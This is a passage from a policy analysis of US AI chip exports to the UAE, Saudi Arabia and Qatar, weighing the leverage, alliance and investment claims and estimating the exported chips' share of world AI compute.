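Customers can also buy from both American and Chinese companies. The Emirati state telecoms company e& launched similar 5G computing platforms with Microsoft and Huawei within a few months of each other, according to CSIS. In 2024 it signed a new agreement with Huawei covering its networks and data centres, and then a $1 billion cloud agreement with Amazon.

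### Permission for each new generation

AI chips become outdated quickly, so a customer that wants to stay near the frontier has to buy each new generation. If every purchase needs an American licence, the US government can ask for something in return each time. This gives it more direct control than software or cloud contracts do, because it doesn't depend on what Nvidia or Microsoft wants.

June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, told EnterpriseAM that Washington can revoke Saudi Arabia's licence for a particular product or user. The UAE has broader access under the July 2026 rule, which lets G42 buy chips without a licence until at least April 2027.

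Washington gives up some of this leverage when it rewards a partner with more secure access. But if it keeps access uncertain, the partner has a reason to look for other suppliers. An Emirati official told the CSIS visitors that "as a partner we need stability". Meanwhile, Huawei was telling the UAE that slow American approvals proved the United States was unreliable.

The leverage also lasts only as long as the American lead. Emirati officials repeatedly said in private that American technological leadership was the main reason they were willing to break with China in AI. The paper warns that they could change course if the United States lost that lead.

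### Shared ownership

Abu Dhabi's investment fund MGX has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Core42, G42's cloud company, is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. Abu Dhabi would lose money on these investments if the companies' secrets reached China or if Washington cut Abu Dhabi off from American AI.

These ties also give the Gulf influence in the United States. An American developer that seeks Gulf money, as Anthropic did in 2025, has a reason to support Gulf access to chips. The Gulf's shareholdings may be small, however. According to EnterpriseAM, when Anthropic filed to sell shares in October 2026, none of its Gulf investors held the 5 percent that would have required disclosure.

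Soliman told the publication that he didn't expect Washington to reverse its policy if the Democrats won the House of Representatives, because there was "a genuine lock-in effect between American hyperscalers and the Gulf". The Democrats won the House a few days later. If he is right that the United States would also find it hard to end the relationship, its threats to withhold chips become less credible.

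### The break with Huawei

G42 made the clearest concession so far, before the large chip deals. In November 2023 the company sold its stakes in ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and in two Chinese hardware companies. It also scrapped Chinese equipment, some of it made by Huawei, that a G42 representative valued at $1.7 to $2 billion. Microsoft officials said their staff had watched the removal of Huawei equipment. Microsoft announced its investment in G42 in April 2024.

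This is good evidence that access to American chips can change a partner's behaviour. But G42 made these changes under the Biden administration, when chips were hard to get and each licence came with conditions. The episode therefore supports conditional access more than exporting in large quantities.

The break was also less complete than it sounded. A G42 representative admitted that much of the discarded equipment had already lost a lot of its value. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that the Chinese investments had moved to Lunate, another Abu Dhabi fund overseen by Sheikh Tahnoon. That same month, the Emirati and Chinese air forces held a joint exercise in Xinjiang. A senior Emirati strategist told the CSIS visitors that full separation from China was "anathema" to the country's policymakers.

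The Saudi company Humain publicly promised not to buy Huawei equipment, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. The promise covers only Humain, so a Saudi bank or ministry could still use Huawei Cloud, which has operated in the kingdom since September 2023.

The Gulf still has other ties to China. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026), a critical history of the deals, reports that the Saudi oil company Aramco has installed DeepSeek's models in its data centres, and that a subsidiary of the Saudi sovereign wealth fund has a $2 billion joint venture with the Chinese computer maker Lenovo. The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026) calls the Gulf's shift towards American suppliers fragile, because Chinese infrastructure is still running there and capable Chinese models are cheap and openly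 available.

Those models are a problem for Sacks's measure because a data centre full of Nvidia chips that runs DeepSeek adds to both the American share of the chip market and China's share of the market for models.

### The war with Iran

The UAE's support in the 2026 war with Iran is the largest strategic benefit the administration associates with the chip deals. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, and Iran responded with thousands of drone and missile strikes on the UAE. The UAE then carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran, intercepted hundreds of missiles and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times.

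The Bureau of Industry and Security cited this support when it loosened its controls in July. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the UAE's new status to its position as a Major Defense Partner and its help in advancing American interests, including in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran.

The order of events makes it unlikely that chips created the alliance. In 2020 the UAE signed the Abraham Accords, which strengthened its ties with Israel. It became a US Major Defense Partner in September 2024, eight months before the large chip framework. Iran's attacks on the UAE also gave its leaders a more immediate reason to fight. They had lobbied Washington against starting the war and changed course only after those attacks.

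G42 had received few, if any, of its promised chips by then. Georgia Adamson, a technology fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, said in early May that Washington had approved only a fraction of them and that none had arrived, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Weigh Risks of U.S.-Gulf Alliances in Global AI Race* (2026). But the Emirati ambassador said that month that a first batch was in the country. Either way, G42 can't have depended much on those chips when the UAE entered the war.

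The prospect of more chips may still have mattered. The Journal reported that after the war began, Emirati officials went directly to the White House to ask for better export status. They pointed out that India had received better trade terms after becoming a Major Defense Partner in 2016. An American official told the paper that the UAE's decision to fight had shown it was a reliable ally.

That exchange suggests chips are useful for bargaining. The UAE wanted them badly, so the United States could offer them in return for military help, or as a reward afterwards. But a country rewarded for its help in one war may expect another reward in the next, whereas proponents of the alliance view expect dependence on American technology to keep it loyal between rewards.

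Sacks instead cited the Iranian strikes to dismiss fears that chips sold to the UAE would end up serving China. *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'* (Combs, 2026) reports that he argued in March that Iran wouldn't be bombing the country's data centres if the chips served China. That isn't strong evidence, because Iran could target a site for serving the United States regardless of who else rents chips there. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because of its role in American military intelligence.

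Qatar is a more recent test case. On 15 November 2026 Qatar, the UAE and Israel signed the San Francisco Declaration, part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Eight days later, the US Commerce Department announced Qatar's chip deal. The timing is consistent with Qatar aligning itself with the United States in exchange for chips, though negotiations over the chips may have begun much earlier. Qatar seems to have committed to little by signing the declaration, which, according to Al-Monitor, sets out a "common understanding" of which technologies need protection and proposes five working groups.

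### The trillion-dollar pledges

The Gulf states have also promised to invest heavily in the United States. The UAE has pledged $1.4 trillion over ten years, and Saudi Arabia up to $1 trillion. In May 2025 the White House put Qatar's figure at $1.2 trillion, but called it "economic exchange", which is broader than investment. Together the three promises come to up to $3.6 trillion.

Much less money has visibly changed hands. Phenomenal World and EnterpriseAM name four large AI deals since the spring of 2025 in which funds from Qatar or Abu Dhabi took part: a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic, a later $30 billion round for the same company, a $20 billion round for xAI, and the $40 billion purchase of Aligned Data Centers.

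These deals total $103 billion, just under 3 percent of the three pledges, and other investors supplied part of that money. The UAE alone would have to invest $140 billion a year to meet its pledge evenly over ten years. The pledges also cover energy, manufacturing and other industries, so the AI deals leave out some of what the Gulf states have spent. Even so, the deals fall far short of showing that the Gulf states are investing the trillions they promised.

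The official figures do little to settle the question. BIS's July 2026 rule in the Federal Register described the UAE as a source of foreign direct investment in the United States "valued at over $1 trillion". The rule gave no dates and didn't separate money already invested from money promised. The Emirati ambassador wrote in March 2026 that the $1.4 trillion plan was on track and would speed up, but he was describing intentions.

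It is also unclear how much of the investment the chip deals caused. Gulf funding for American AI companies had already grown fivefold in 2024, according to Phenomenal World. MGX invested in OpenAI that October, and in January 2025 it became one of the first investors in the Stargate Project, OpenAI's plan to build data centres in the United States. Investment accelerated after President Trump's visit to the Gulf in May 2025, which suggests that the deals may have increased it. But by then AI companies were raising far more from other investors too, so some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

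BIS said in July that the UAE had reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in AI infrastructure in the United States. If that money builds data centres that would otherwise have lacked funding, it could give American developers more compute and offset some of the capacity sent to Abu Dhabi. Core42's sites in New York and Minneapolis will have a combined 80 megawatts, compared with 200 for the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, though it isn't clear whether those US sites count towards the commitment.

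### The World Liberty Financial controversy

Critics suspect that private business deals influenced the chip decisions. On 16 January 2025, four days before Trump's second inauguration, an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company run by members of the Trump and Witkoff families. Steve Witkoff is the president's special envoy for peace missions. G42, which Tahnoon chairs, was seeking American chips at the time.

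In a second transaction that spring, shortly before the president's visit to the Gulf, MGX invested $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, paying in a digital currency issued by World Liberty. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale of the World Liberty stake, according to the Journal's article in the Hindustan Times.

At a House hearing in July 2026, Democratic Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, and said the arrangement "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". Kessler replied that he hadn't discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives, and he defended the new rule as one of the administration's most significant achievements.

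The White House denies any conflict of interest. World Liberty's spokesman said neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in the transaction and called claims of a link to chip policy "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). A shareholder of Circle, another digital-currency company, filed a lawsuit in October 2026 alleging that the investments violated the constitutional ban on officials accepting payments from foreign states. Circle said it had no part in the case.

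The public evidence shows a large financial interest and a sequence of events that suggests influence, but it doesn't show that the payments caused the approvals. Other explanations are plausible. Emirati officials were already asking for chips in the last two years of the Biden administration, and Humain received the same allowance as G42 in November 2025. The war gave Washington a further reason to improve the UAE's status in 2026. These explanations don't rule out private influence, since a decision can have several causes.

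More evidence may come after Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Robert Garcia, who is due to chair the House Oversight Committee, has said the committee will examine the Trump family's cryptocurrency deals. Meyer reports in *Democrats are preparing to probe the Trump family's finances* that the president said he knew "nothing" about World Liberty and that a White House spokeswoman dismissed the planned inquiries as a sham.

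The controversy weakens the argument that exports build lasting alliances, even if the allegations are false. Alliances can bring benefits over decades only if they survive changes of government in Washington, and a future administration may be less willing to honour deals that its party regards as corrupt.

### What the Gulf states want

The Gulf governments want sources of income other than oil and gas. Emirati strategists told the CSIS visitors that they aimed for AI to make up 20 percent of the country's non-oil economy by 2031. Saudi Arabia's Humain wants to run 6.6 gigawatts of data centres by 2034 and is testing a voice-controlled product that it hopes could one day compete with Windows. Both countries expect to sell AI services abroad as well as use them at home.

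They also want to be free to deal with both the United States and China. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant minister, said in November 2024 that the countries best able to navigate between the two get the most out of both. On this reasoning, the UAE can separate from China in AI, where American technology is better, while keeping its trade with China and its Chinese telecoms equipment.

Soliman told EnterpriseAM that by becoming part of America's computing network, the Gulf is moving towards an autonomy that "no single external power can fully gatekeep". Open models, cheap energy and its own capital would all help. If he is right, this counts against the argument that exports give Washington lasting influence. That influence would be greatest in the first few years, when the Gulf most needs American chips and expertise, and would shrink over the decades in which the alliance is supposed to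 bring its benefits.

Gulf rulers' need for American protection may hold the relationship together for longer. Phenomenal World argues that Gulf investment in American technology is partly a way to secure Washington's support for the ruling families, and notes that approval of chip exports to Saudi Arabia came alongside a defence agreement and large arms purchases. Gulf money and American security were already closely linked in the 1970s. If this need for protection keeps the Gulf states on the American side, the alliance could well last for decades, but the United States might have kept it while exporting far fewer chips.

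## The view that the right terms avoid the trade-off

Some writers think the United States doesn't have to choose between compute and alliances. SemiAnalysis and the Middle East Institute argue that Gulf data centres add to the compute American companies can use, because the region has electricity and money to spare. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and at the Carnegie Endowment think exports can serve both aims, but only if the US government sets the right conditions.

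### Electricity and money from the Gulf

Three days after BIS announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, SemiAnalysis wrote that the deals "do not weaken compute availability for the US" but strengthen it. Its analysts thought American power grids were reaching their limits while the Gulf was offering cheap energy. They thought Europe could have helped, but it was short of power and slow to issue permits.

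If American sites lack the electricity to run a chip, its displacement rate is zero, and an American company that runs it in Abu Dhabi gains compute. SemiAnalysis expected American companies, starting with Microsoft, to run or rent most of the chips, which would also make the usable share high.

The firm gave two reasons to expect trouble with financing. The largest technology companies used to pay for their own data centres, but by 2025 even they were turning to investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone. More than 150 smaller companies that rent out GPUs had weaker credit, and a single rise in interest rates could end one of their projects. Gulf funds could lend or invest more cheaply, and their money would pay for data centres that would not otherwise be built, some of them in the United States.

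This shortage looks less serious now. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026. Extra money or electricity also adds compute only if manufacturers can supply more chips. If chip factories are the bottleneck, a new power plant in Abu Dhabi would only change where the chips go.

SemiAnalysis sells forecasts of the data-centre and chip markets, so it has a commercial interest in their growth. In the Gulf, it expected G42 alone to order hundreds of thousands of GPUs for 2026, far more than the 35,000 that the Commerce Department authorised.

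Mohammed Soliman (2026) makes a similar argument about energy in *AI, the Gulf, and the US*, written for the Middle East Institute. He calls the Gulf an "external accelerator" for American AI and predicts that energy, not chips, will be the real constraint. He published this two days before the war with Iran began, so his confidence in the region predates the strikes on its data centres.

By his own figures, the Gulf's contribution would be modest. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Qatar plan 8 to 10 gigawatts of AI capacity, about 3 to 5 percent of the 200 to 300 gigawatts he expects the world to try to add within five years. He also cites a forecast that all data centres in the six Gulf monarchies will reach only 3.3 gigawatts by 2030.

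The Gulf could probably power what it has planned. Running 10 gigawatts around the clock would take about 88 terawatt-hours a year, or 11 percent of the roughly 800 that Phillips-Robins and colleagues say the Gulf countries generated in 2023. But the United States generated 4,300, so the Gulf can't replace American electricity on a large scale.

### Frontier training in the closest allies

The CNAS report *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) recommends that the United States and its closest allies keep the largest computing clusters and the training of the most advanced models. American companies would supply smaller, "subfrontier" amounts of compute to other partners, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia.

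Janet Egan would trust only Australia and the United Kingdom to host frontier training. Both already share sensitive military technology with the United States through the AUKUS security partnership. Australia has land and energy, and it has hosted Pine Gap, a secret joint facility with the United States, since the 1960s. The United Kingdom has strong AI researchers but expensive electricity. Egan used to work in the Australian prime minister's department, which may have influenced her choice. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risks, supported the report.

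Dividing the work this way could lower the displacement rate. If Microsoft serves customers in Egypt from Abu Dhabi instead of the United States, it can use more of its US chips for research. But if it would never have served those customers from the United States, the exports free up no chips there, and an American developer might have used the exported chips.

Egan doesn't say how much compute counts as subfrontier, which makes her rule hard to apply. She cites one forecast that training a leading model will require 5 gigawatts as early as 2030, and another that puts the figure as high as 8. At its planned size of 5 gigawatts, the Abu Dhabi campus might be large enough to train such a model. Her support for continuing the Emirati partnership therefore fits her first aim only if Washington limits the size of the campus or the work done there.

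When Washington announced the deals, two of the Carnegie authors, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), suggested numbers in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*. They considered tens of thousands of chips over two to three years a manageable risk, but warned that more than about 400,000 H100-equivalents within two years would put Saudi or Emirati companies on track to build frontier-scale data centres.

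The reported UAE figures imply that each newer chip counts as three to five H100s. On this basis, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would equal 105,000 to 175,000 H100s, well below that limit. Qatar's state-backed QAI may receive 300,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, which is around the limit. But the frontier will have moved by then, so the same amount will give QAI less of a chance to compete.

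The 2026 Carnegie paper *The Compute Coalition* sets no such limit. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want export rules that favour democracies, so that companies find it easier to build there than elsewhere. They see the AI Diffusion Rule as one model, but would negotiate the new rules with allies instead of imposing them. The rules would also include common security standards for data centres.

Favouring democracies doesn't mean fewer American chips go abroad. It could raise the share that stays usable, if a data centre in Canada or Australia is less likely to become unavailable than one in Abu Dhabi. But the benefit depends on who rents the chips. A Canadian data centre full of local customers gives an American developer no more compute for research than an Emirati one does.

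The CNAS and Carnegie papers don't represent fully independent judgements. Egan thanks Sam Winter-Levy, one of the Carnegie authors, for comments on her draft.

### American operators

Neither paper says what share of the exported chips American companies should operate. In their 2025 article, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended that if a few companies received very large shipments, they should be joint ventures with American companies or subsidiaries of them. Washington would then have an American company to hold responsible if chips went missing or customers misused them.

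Under the actual deals, American operators would reportedly receive four-fifths of the chips sent to the UAE and two-thirds of those sent to Qatar. Even if American developers could use everything those operators install, they could lose up to 20% of the chips sent to the UAE and 33% of those sent to Qatar, so Qatar's terms are worse for the United States by this measure.

Qatar's figures are also upper limits. If QAI bought all 100,000 of its chips while American companies installed only 50,000 of their 200,000, the American share would be one-third, half of what the announced figures imply. The US government could prevent this by releasing QAI's chips only as American operators install theirs, but neither government has announced such a rule.

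The AI Diffusion Rule would instead have let a trusted American company place up to 7 percent of its compute in any one of a broad group of countries, including the Gulf states, as long as most of its total stayed in the United States. A company with a million chips could have put 70,000 in the UAE, and would have had to expand elsewhere before adding more. This kind of limit ties exports to growth at home, whereas American companies could meet a four-fifths share while moving most of their chips to Abu Dhabi.

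### Security rules

Egan wants Gulf data centres to meet strict physical and computer security standards, and to check who their customers are so that Chinese users can't rent compute under another name. She suggests starting from the security requirements in the AI Diffusion Rule. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would also make recipients cut their financial ties to China, remove Chinese equipment, report regularly on where their chips are, and ask Washington before passing them on.

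These rules mainly protect against leaks to China, a loss that the formula leaves out, but they can also raise the usable share. A trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, may have cost billions of dollars to produce, yet SemiAnalysis notes that they fit into a few terabytes, which makes them comparatively easy to steal. A developer that doesn't trust a data centre won't send its best model there. It might use the site to answer customers' questions with an older model, but not for its own research.

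The rules also need enforcement. Nvidia has suggested software that reports a chip's location, but SemiAnalysis warns that anyone with physical access to the chip could fake the signal, and recommends unannounced inspections. Egan wants the government to fund research into more secure ways to check location, and to give BIS more staff. She cites an estimate that smugglers took about 140,000 GPUs into China in 2024, when BIS's enforcement budget was about $57 million.

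The UAE has agreed to some of these conditions. Talal Al Kaissi, who runs G42's cloud company Core42, says an agreement between the US and UAE governments led to a "regulated technology environment", with controls on the chips and remote access to them. After Washington relaxed its licensing rules in July 2026, he said these controls would stay in place, according to The National's *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (2026). Core42 benefits from the relaxation, so independent inspections would be better evidence than his assurance.

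### More electricity in the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues also want democracies to build data centres faster at home, since in their financial model delay costs a data centre more than expensive electricity does. They recommend quicker reviews for projects that use clean energy or pay for improvements to the grid, and they oppose subsidies for an industry already so profitable. Charging companies for their place in the queue for power would help too. People in the industry told them that developers drop two-thirds of their requests for power when they have to pay.

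Changes to how grids operate could release far more power than the Gulf has offered. The Texas grid lets new power plants connect before it has finished upgrading its transmission lines. Connecting there takes two to three years, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the country. The paper also cites an International Energy Agency estimate that the United States and the European Union could support 110 gigawatts of new data centres, 22 times the planned size of the Abu Dhabi campus, if the new sites reduced their demand 1 percent of the time.

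However, this proposal would raise the displacement rate in the formula. Exporting a chip takes little computing capacity from American developers while their own sites lack power. Once those sites have power, every chip sent to G42 could have run in the United States. The Carnegie proposal therefore avoids the trade-off by reducing the need for Gulf data centres, while the SemiAnalysis argument depends on the American power shortage continuing.

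### Matching investment

Washington has also asked for investment in American data centres in return for chips. According to Egan, the UAE framework requires G42 to build an equivalent facility in the United States for every one it builds at home. AzerNEWS's *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips* cites a March 2026 Bloomberg report that Washington intended to reserve large exports for allies that offered strict security guarantees and matching investment in American AI.

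Qatar's published terms are weaker than the UAE's. The Qatari commerce ministry said its partnership with the United States would "encourage reciprocal investments" between companies. Arab News' *Qatar, US sign AI pact and critical minerals deal* notes that the state news agency's account disclosed no financial commitments. The full agreement may contain more, but so far there is no public sign of a one-for-one requirement like the UAE's.

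Such a requirement helps American developers only if a lack of money is holding back construction. If chips are scarce, the new American site competes with everyone else for them, and if electricity is scarce, it may take power that an American company would have used. The site adds compute when Gulf investors pay for chips, power plants and buildings that wouldn't otherwise exist, and American developers can rent that compute.

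Matching the first gigawatt of the Abu Dhabi campus would take another gigawatt in the United States. The 80 megawatts planned for Core42's sites in New York and Minneapolis are 8 percent of that. SemiAnalysis had thought the New York campus alone might pass 200 megawatts in 2026.

Saudi investment is even harder to count. SemiAnalysis wrote that DataVolt, a Saudi data-centre developer, would invest $20 billion in American data centres. Egan describes a $20 billion partnership with America's Super Micro Computer that covers both Saudi Arabia and the United States. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy warned in 2025 that such pledges often include projects already under way. Washington could avoid this problem by releasing chips only as new American capacity starts operating.

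### Leverage after the chips arrive

Critics of the conditional approach expect conditions to weaken as the partner becomes more important to the United States, and the UAE's record gives them some support. In 2024 Washington did not approve advanced chips for a Microsoft-run data centre in the UAE until G42 had agreed to break with its Chinese partners, but by July 2026 G42 could buy chips without a licence. The July rule also exempted Microsoft, OpenAI and other American companies from the licensing process for their Emirati data centres, according to the Hindustan Times.

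Washington may have relaxed the rules to reward the UAE for following them, rather than because it gave in to pressure. But the Commerce Department gave Emirati help in the war as a reason, and that help is little evidence of whether G42's data centres are secure. The UAE also hosts American bases and has promised large investments, so Washington has more to lose if it enforces the terms strictly.

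Supporters of conditions reply that the UAE will keep needing new chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy say Washington's strongest tool is the threat to refuse future licences, because AI chips last only three to five years. Egan adds that China can't yet replace America as a supplier, since it struggles to make enough chips for its own developers. She recognises that this could change, and asks what would happen if the UAE built up enough compute to stop needing American partners.

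Refusing to sell a country new chips takes time to have much effect. If the country has bought the same number each year and each chip lasts four years, it still has three-quarters of its working chips a year after the supply stops. A government that plans to run data centres for decades would take the threat of a cutoff seriously. The threat would matter much less to a government that expected AI to transform the world within months, and it is harder to say whether a partner would honour its terms in such a crisis.

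The UAE faces its first deadline in April 2027, when G42's licence-free access expires. To keep it, G42 must either obtain fresh approval from the Commerce Department or become an American company. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that the second option appears in a 17-word clause of a rule about 5,000 words long, and that export-control experts don't know what it means. G42 might only have to register in an American state, or might have to sell a majority stake to American investors.

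People familiar with the discussions said in July that Emirati officials had indicated G42 would become mostly American-owned. By November, G42 would say only that it was assessing its options. If G42 qualifies as an American company, the share of its chips counted as American-operated will rise from zero to 100 percent, even if the same staff continue to run them for the same customers.

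## How much compute is involved

The deals are stated variously in chips, gigawatts and dollars. Converted to common units, the chips the US has authorised for the Gulf are around 1 or 2 percent of one year's world supply, and the largest promises would take 5 to 10 percent.

### Chips and gigawatts

The Middle East Institute estimates that one gigawatt can power roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts a chip. The ratio is almost the same at OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate was running 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts in December 2025. At 2 kilowatts a chip, the 35,000 chips approved for G42 need about 70 megawatts, and Qatar's 300,000 need about 600.

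Newer chips use more power. The Vera Rubins in Humain's plan need about 3.3 kilowatts each. Qatar's agreement runs through 2028, so many of its chips may be Vera Rubins or later models. If all of them were Vera Rubins, they would need about a gigawatt.

A gigawatt is about the size of the largest AI data centre operating today. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, Tennessee, first with about 946 megawatts. It was still the largest by computing power in November, according to Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution*, which uses Epoch's data. But Qatar will receive its chips over about two years, and a gigawatt will be less remarkable by then. AI computing already draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

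Electrical power is only a rough guide to computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100s on 1.1 gigawatts. Colossus 2 has the capacity of 1.1 million H100s and uses less electricity.

### A common unit

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts every chip into H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as about 2.3 H100s. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because AI companies now widely use it for both training and inference.

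A Blackwell chip is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. At 430,000 to 500,000 chips per gigawatt, Colossus 2 would hold 407,000 to 473,000 Blackwells. Its total compute equals 1.1 million H100s, or 2.3 to 2.7 per Blackwell. The reported UAE figures imply a higher ratio, three to five H100s per chip, but they may refer to later chips or use a different measure. At 2.5 H100s per chip, the 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain equal 175,000 H100s.

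The newest chips outperform older ones by more than this when they run AI agents, because that work depends heavily on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. Epoch has a separate index for this work, which the Russian technology site iXBT describes in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). By this index, a GB300 does the work of eight H200s, the H100's successor, and a Vera Rubin chip does 2.2 times as much as a GB300. In mid-2026 the Blackwell family supplied about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running agents but 50 percent of its peak computing power.

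The Gulf's Blackwell chips therefore make up a larger share of the world's capacity for running agents than of its H100-equivalents, by a factor of about 1.5. This matters for the scarcity argument, in which the chips are mainly used to run automated researchers. However, the index gives the hardware's theoretical performance. When Epoch tested a GB300 with the Chinese model Kimi K3, the hardware reached only about half the predicted output.

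### The world's supply

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The total sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, it would have reached about 32 million by mid-2026.

A second calculation gives a higher world total, equivalent to about 44 million H100s. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that the 60 or so largest AI sites have the capacity of 12 million H100s, about 27 percent of the compute deployed worldwide. Some of those sites are still under construction, so the total may include chips that aren't yet running.

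If the total grew 2.6-fold in a year, about 62 percent of it is less than a year old. Chipmakers therefore sold between 20 and 27 million H100-equivalents in the year to mid-2026. Epoch's estimates for individual chips can be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, so the true range is wider.

### The exports' share

The table compares each stage of the deals with that year's supply. It counts every exported chip as a Blackwell.

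| Stage | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of world supply | Share of Nvidia's data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered: no published count; the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, if full | 86,000 | 0.2 million | About 1% | About 2% |
| Authorised: G42 and Humain, 2025 | 70,000 | 0.2 million | Under 1% | About 1% |
| Authorised: Qatar, average per year | 150,000 | 0.4 million | 1.5–2% | About 3% |
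| Promised: UAE framework, per year | 500,000 | 1.25 million | 5–6% | About 10% |
| Promised: UAE, Qatar, Humain and Israel, per year | 820,000 | 2 million | 8–10% | About 16% |

The first row is an upper limit, because builders were still fitting out those buildings in August 2026. The authorised rows omit Microsoft's licences, which covered the equivalent of 81,900 A100s. Even if each of those older chips counted as a full H100, they would add less than half a percent. The last row spreads Humain's 600,000 chips over five years and Israel's 200,000 over four. It probably overstates the total, because some of Humain's chips are meant for American sites.

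The evidence for the sales column is weaker. The U.S. Department of Commerce values Qatar's chips at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion, or $67,000 a chip. The table uses that price for all the deals. Epoch AI records $131.4 billion in data-centre revenue for Nvidia from February to October 2025, or about $175 billion a year. The table uses twice that annual revenue because most of the exports would come later and Nvidia's sales have been growing quickly. Using the 2025 rate instead would double every share in the column.

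The shares are higher when measured against Nvidia's sales, partly because other companies also supply AI chips. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, equivalent in computing capacity to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is more than twice the capacity of Qatar's entire allowance if the allowance is counted as Blackwells.

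Supply is also growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and Epoch AI sees signs of a slowdown but can't distinguish them from chance. If this pace continues and Qatar buys Vera Rubins, each with the computing power of 2.2 Blackwells, its purchases would be about 1 percent of world supply in 2027 and less than half a percent in 2028. The UAE's 500,000 chips a year would be about 3 percent in 2027. A fixed number of chips would be a smaller share each year, even if the buyer always got the newest model.

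Counting physical chips would make the exports look smaller still. New York Times reporters Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, who also draw on Epoch, write in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* that the world has about 20 million AI chips and is on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028. Qatar's 300,000 would be less than 0.2 percent of the increase. But the forecast has the number of chips doubling every nine months, which matches Epoch's figure for computing power. Computing power grows faster than the number of chips because each generation is more powerful. At Humain's ratio of power use to Blackwell chips, another 180 million chips would need more than 400 gigawatts, so the forecast is probably too high.

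Soliman (2025), in *From Crude to Compute*, predicts that the six Gulf monarchies could account for 5 to 10 percent of new AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade. He bases this on their chip deals, cheap energy, capital and political commitment, but says the outcome depends on American export approvals. The prediction is close to the table's figures for promised chips but well above what has been authorised. Two months later, his own figures for planned Gulf capacity implied a lower share of 3 to 5 percent. The General Catalyst Institute supported the paper, and Soliman works for a consultancy that advises on technology and energy.

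The plans are also unsettled. Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* gives Humain's 2030 target as 1.9 gigawatts, while The National gives about 3. In an April 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Josh You wrote that even a long war with Iran probably wouldn't affect worldwide compute growth much unless it escalated dramatically. This is consistent with the Gulf's share being a few percent.

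### Who has the compute now

The United States has received far more AI compute than any other country, and its share is rising. According to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that uses Epoch's import data, it received 60 to 63 percent of the world's new compute each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. Exports to the Gulf haven't reversed the trend yet, although most of the promised chips would arrive later. The European Union has less than 5 percent of high-performance AI compute, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

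China received 18 percent of the chips sold since 2022 but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. Its domestic production is small. Huawei will make less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that figure could fall to about 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

China has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached this figure by adding up every known source of chips, and a separate estimate based on what Chinese AI models need was nearly the same. The article claims accuracy only to within an order of magnitude, because nobody knows how many chips smugglers bring in or how much capacity Chinese companies rent.

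Qatar's 300,000 chips, counted as Blackwells, would equal more than a quarter of China's compute but less than 3 percent of the world's. Smuggling is also large relative to China's compute. Epoch's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, nearly four times the combined allowance of G42 and Humain. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

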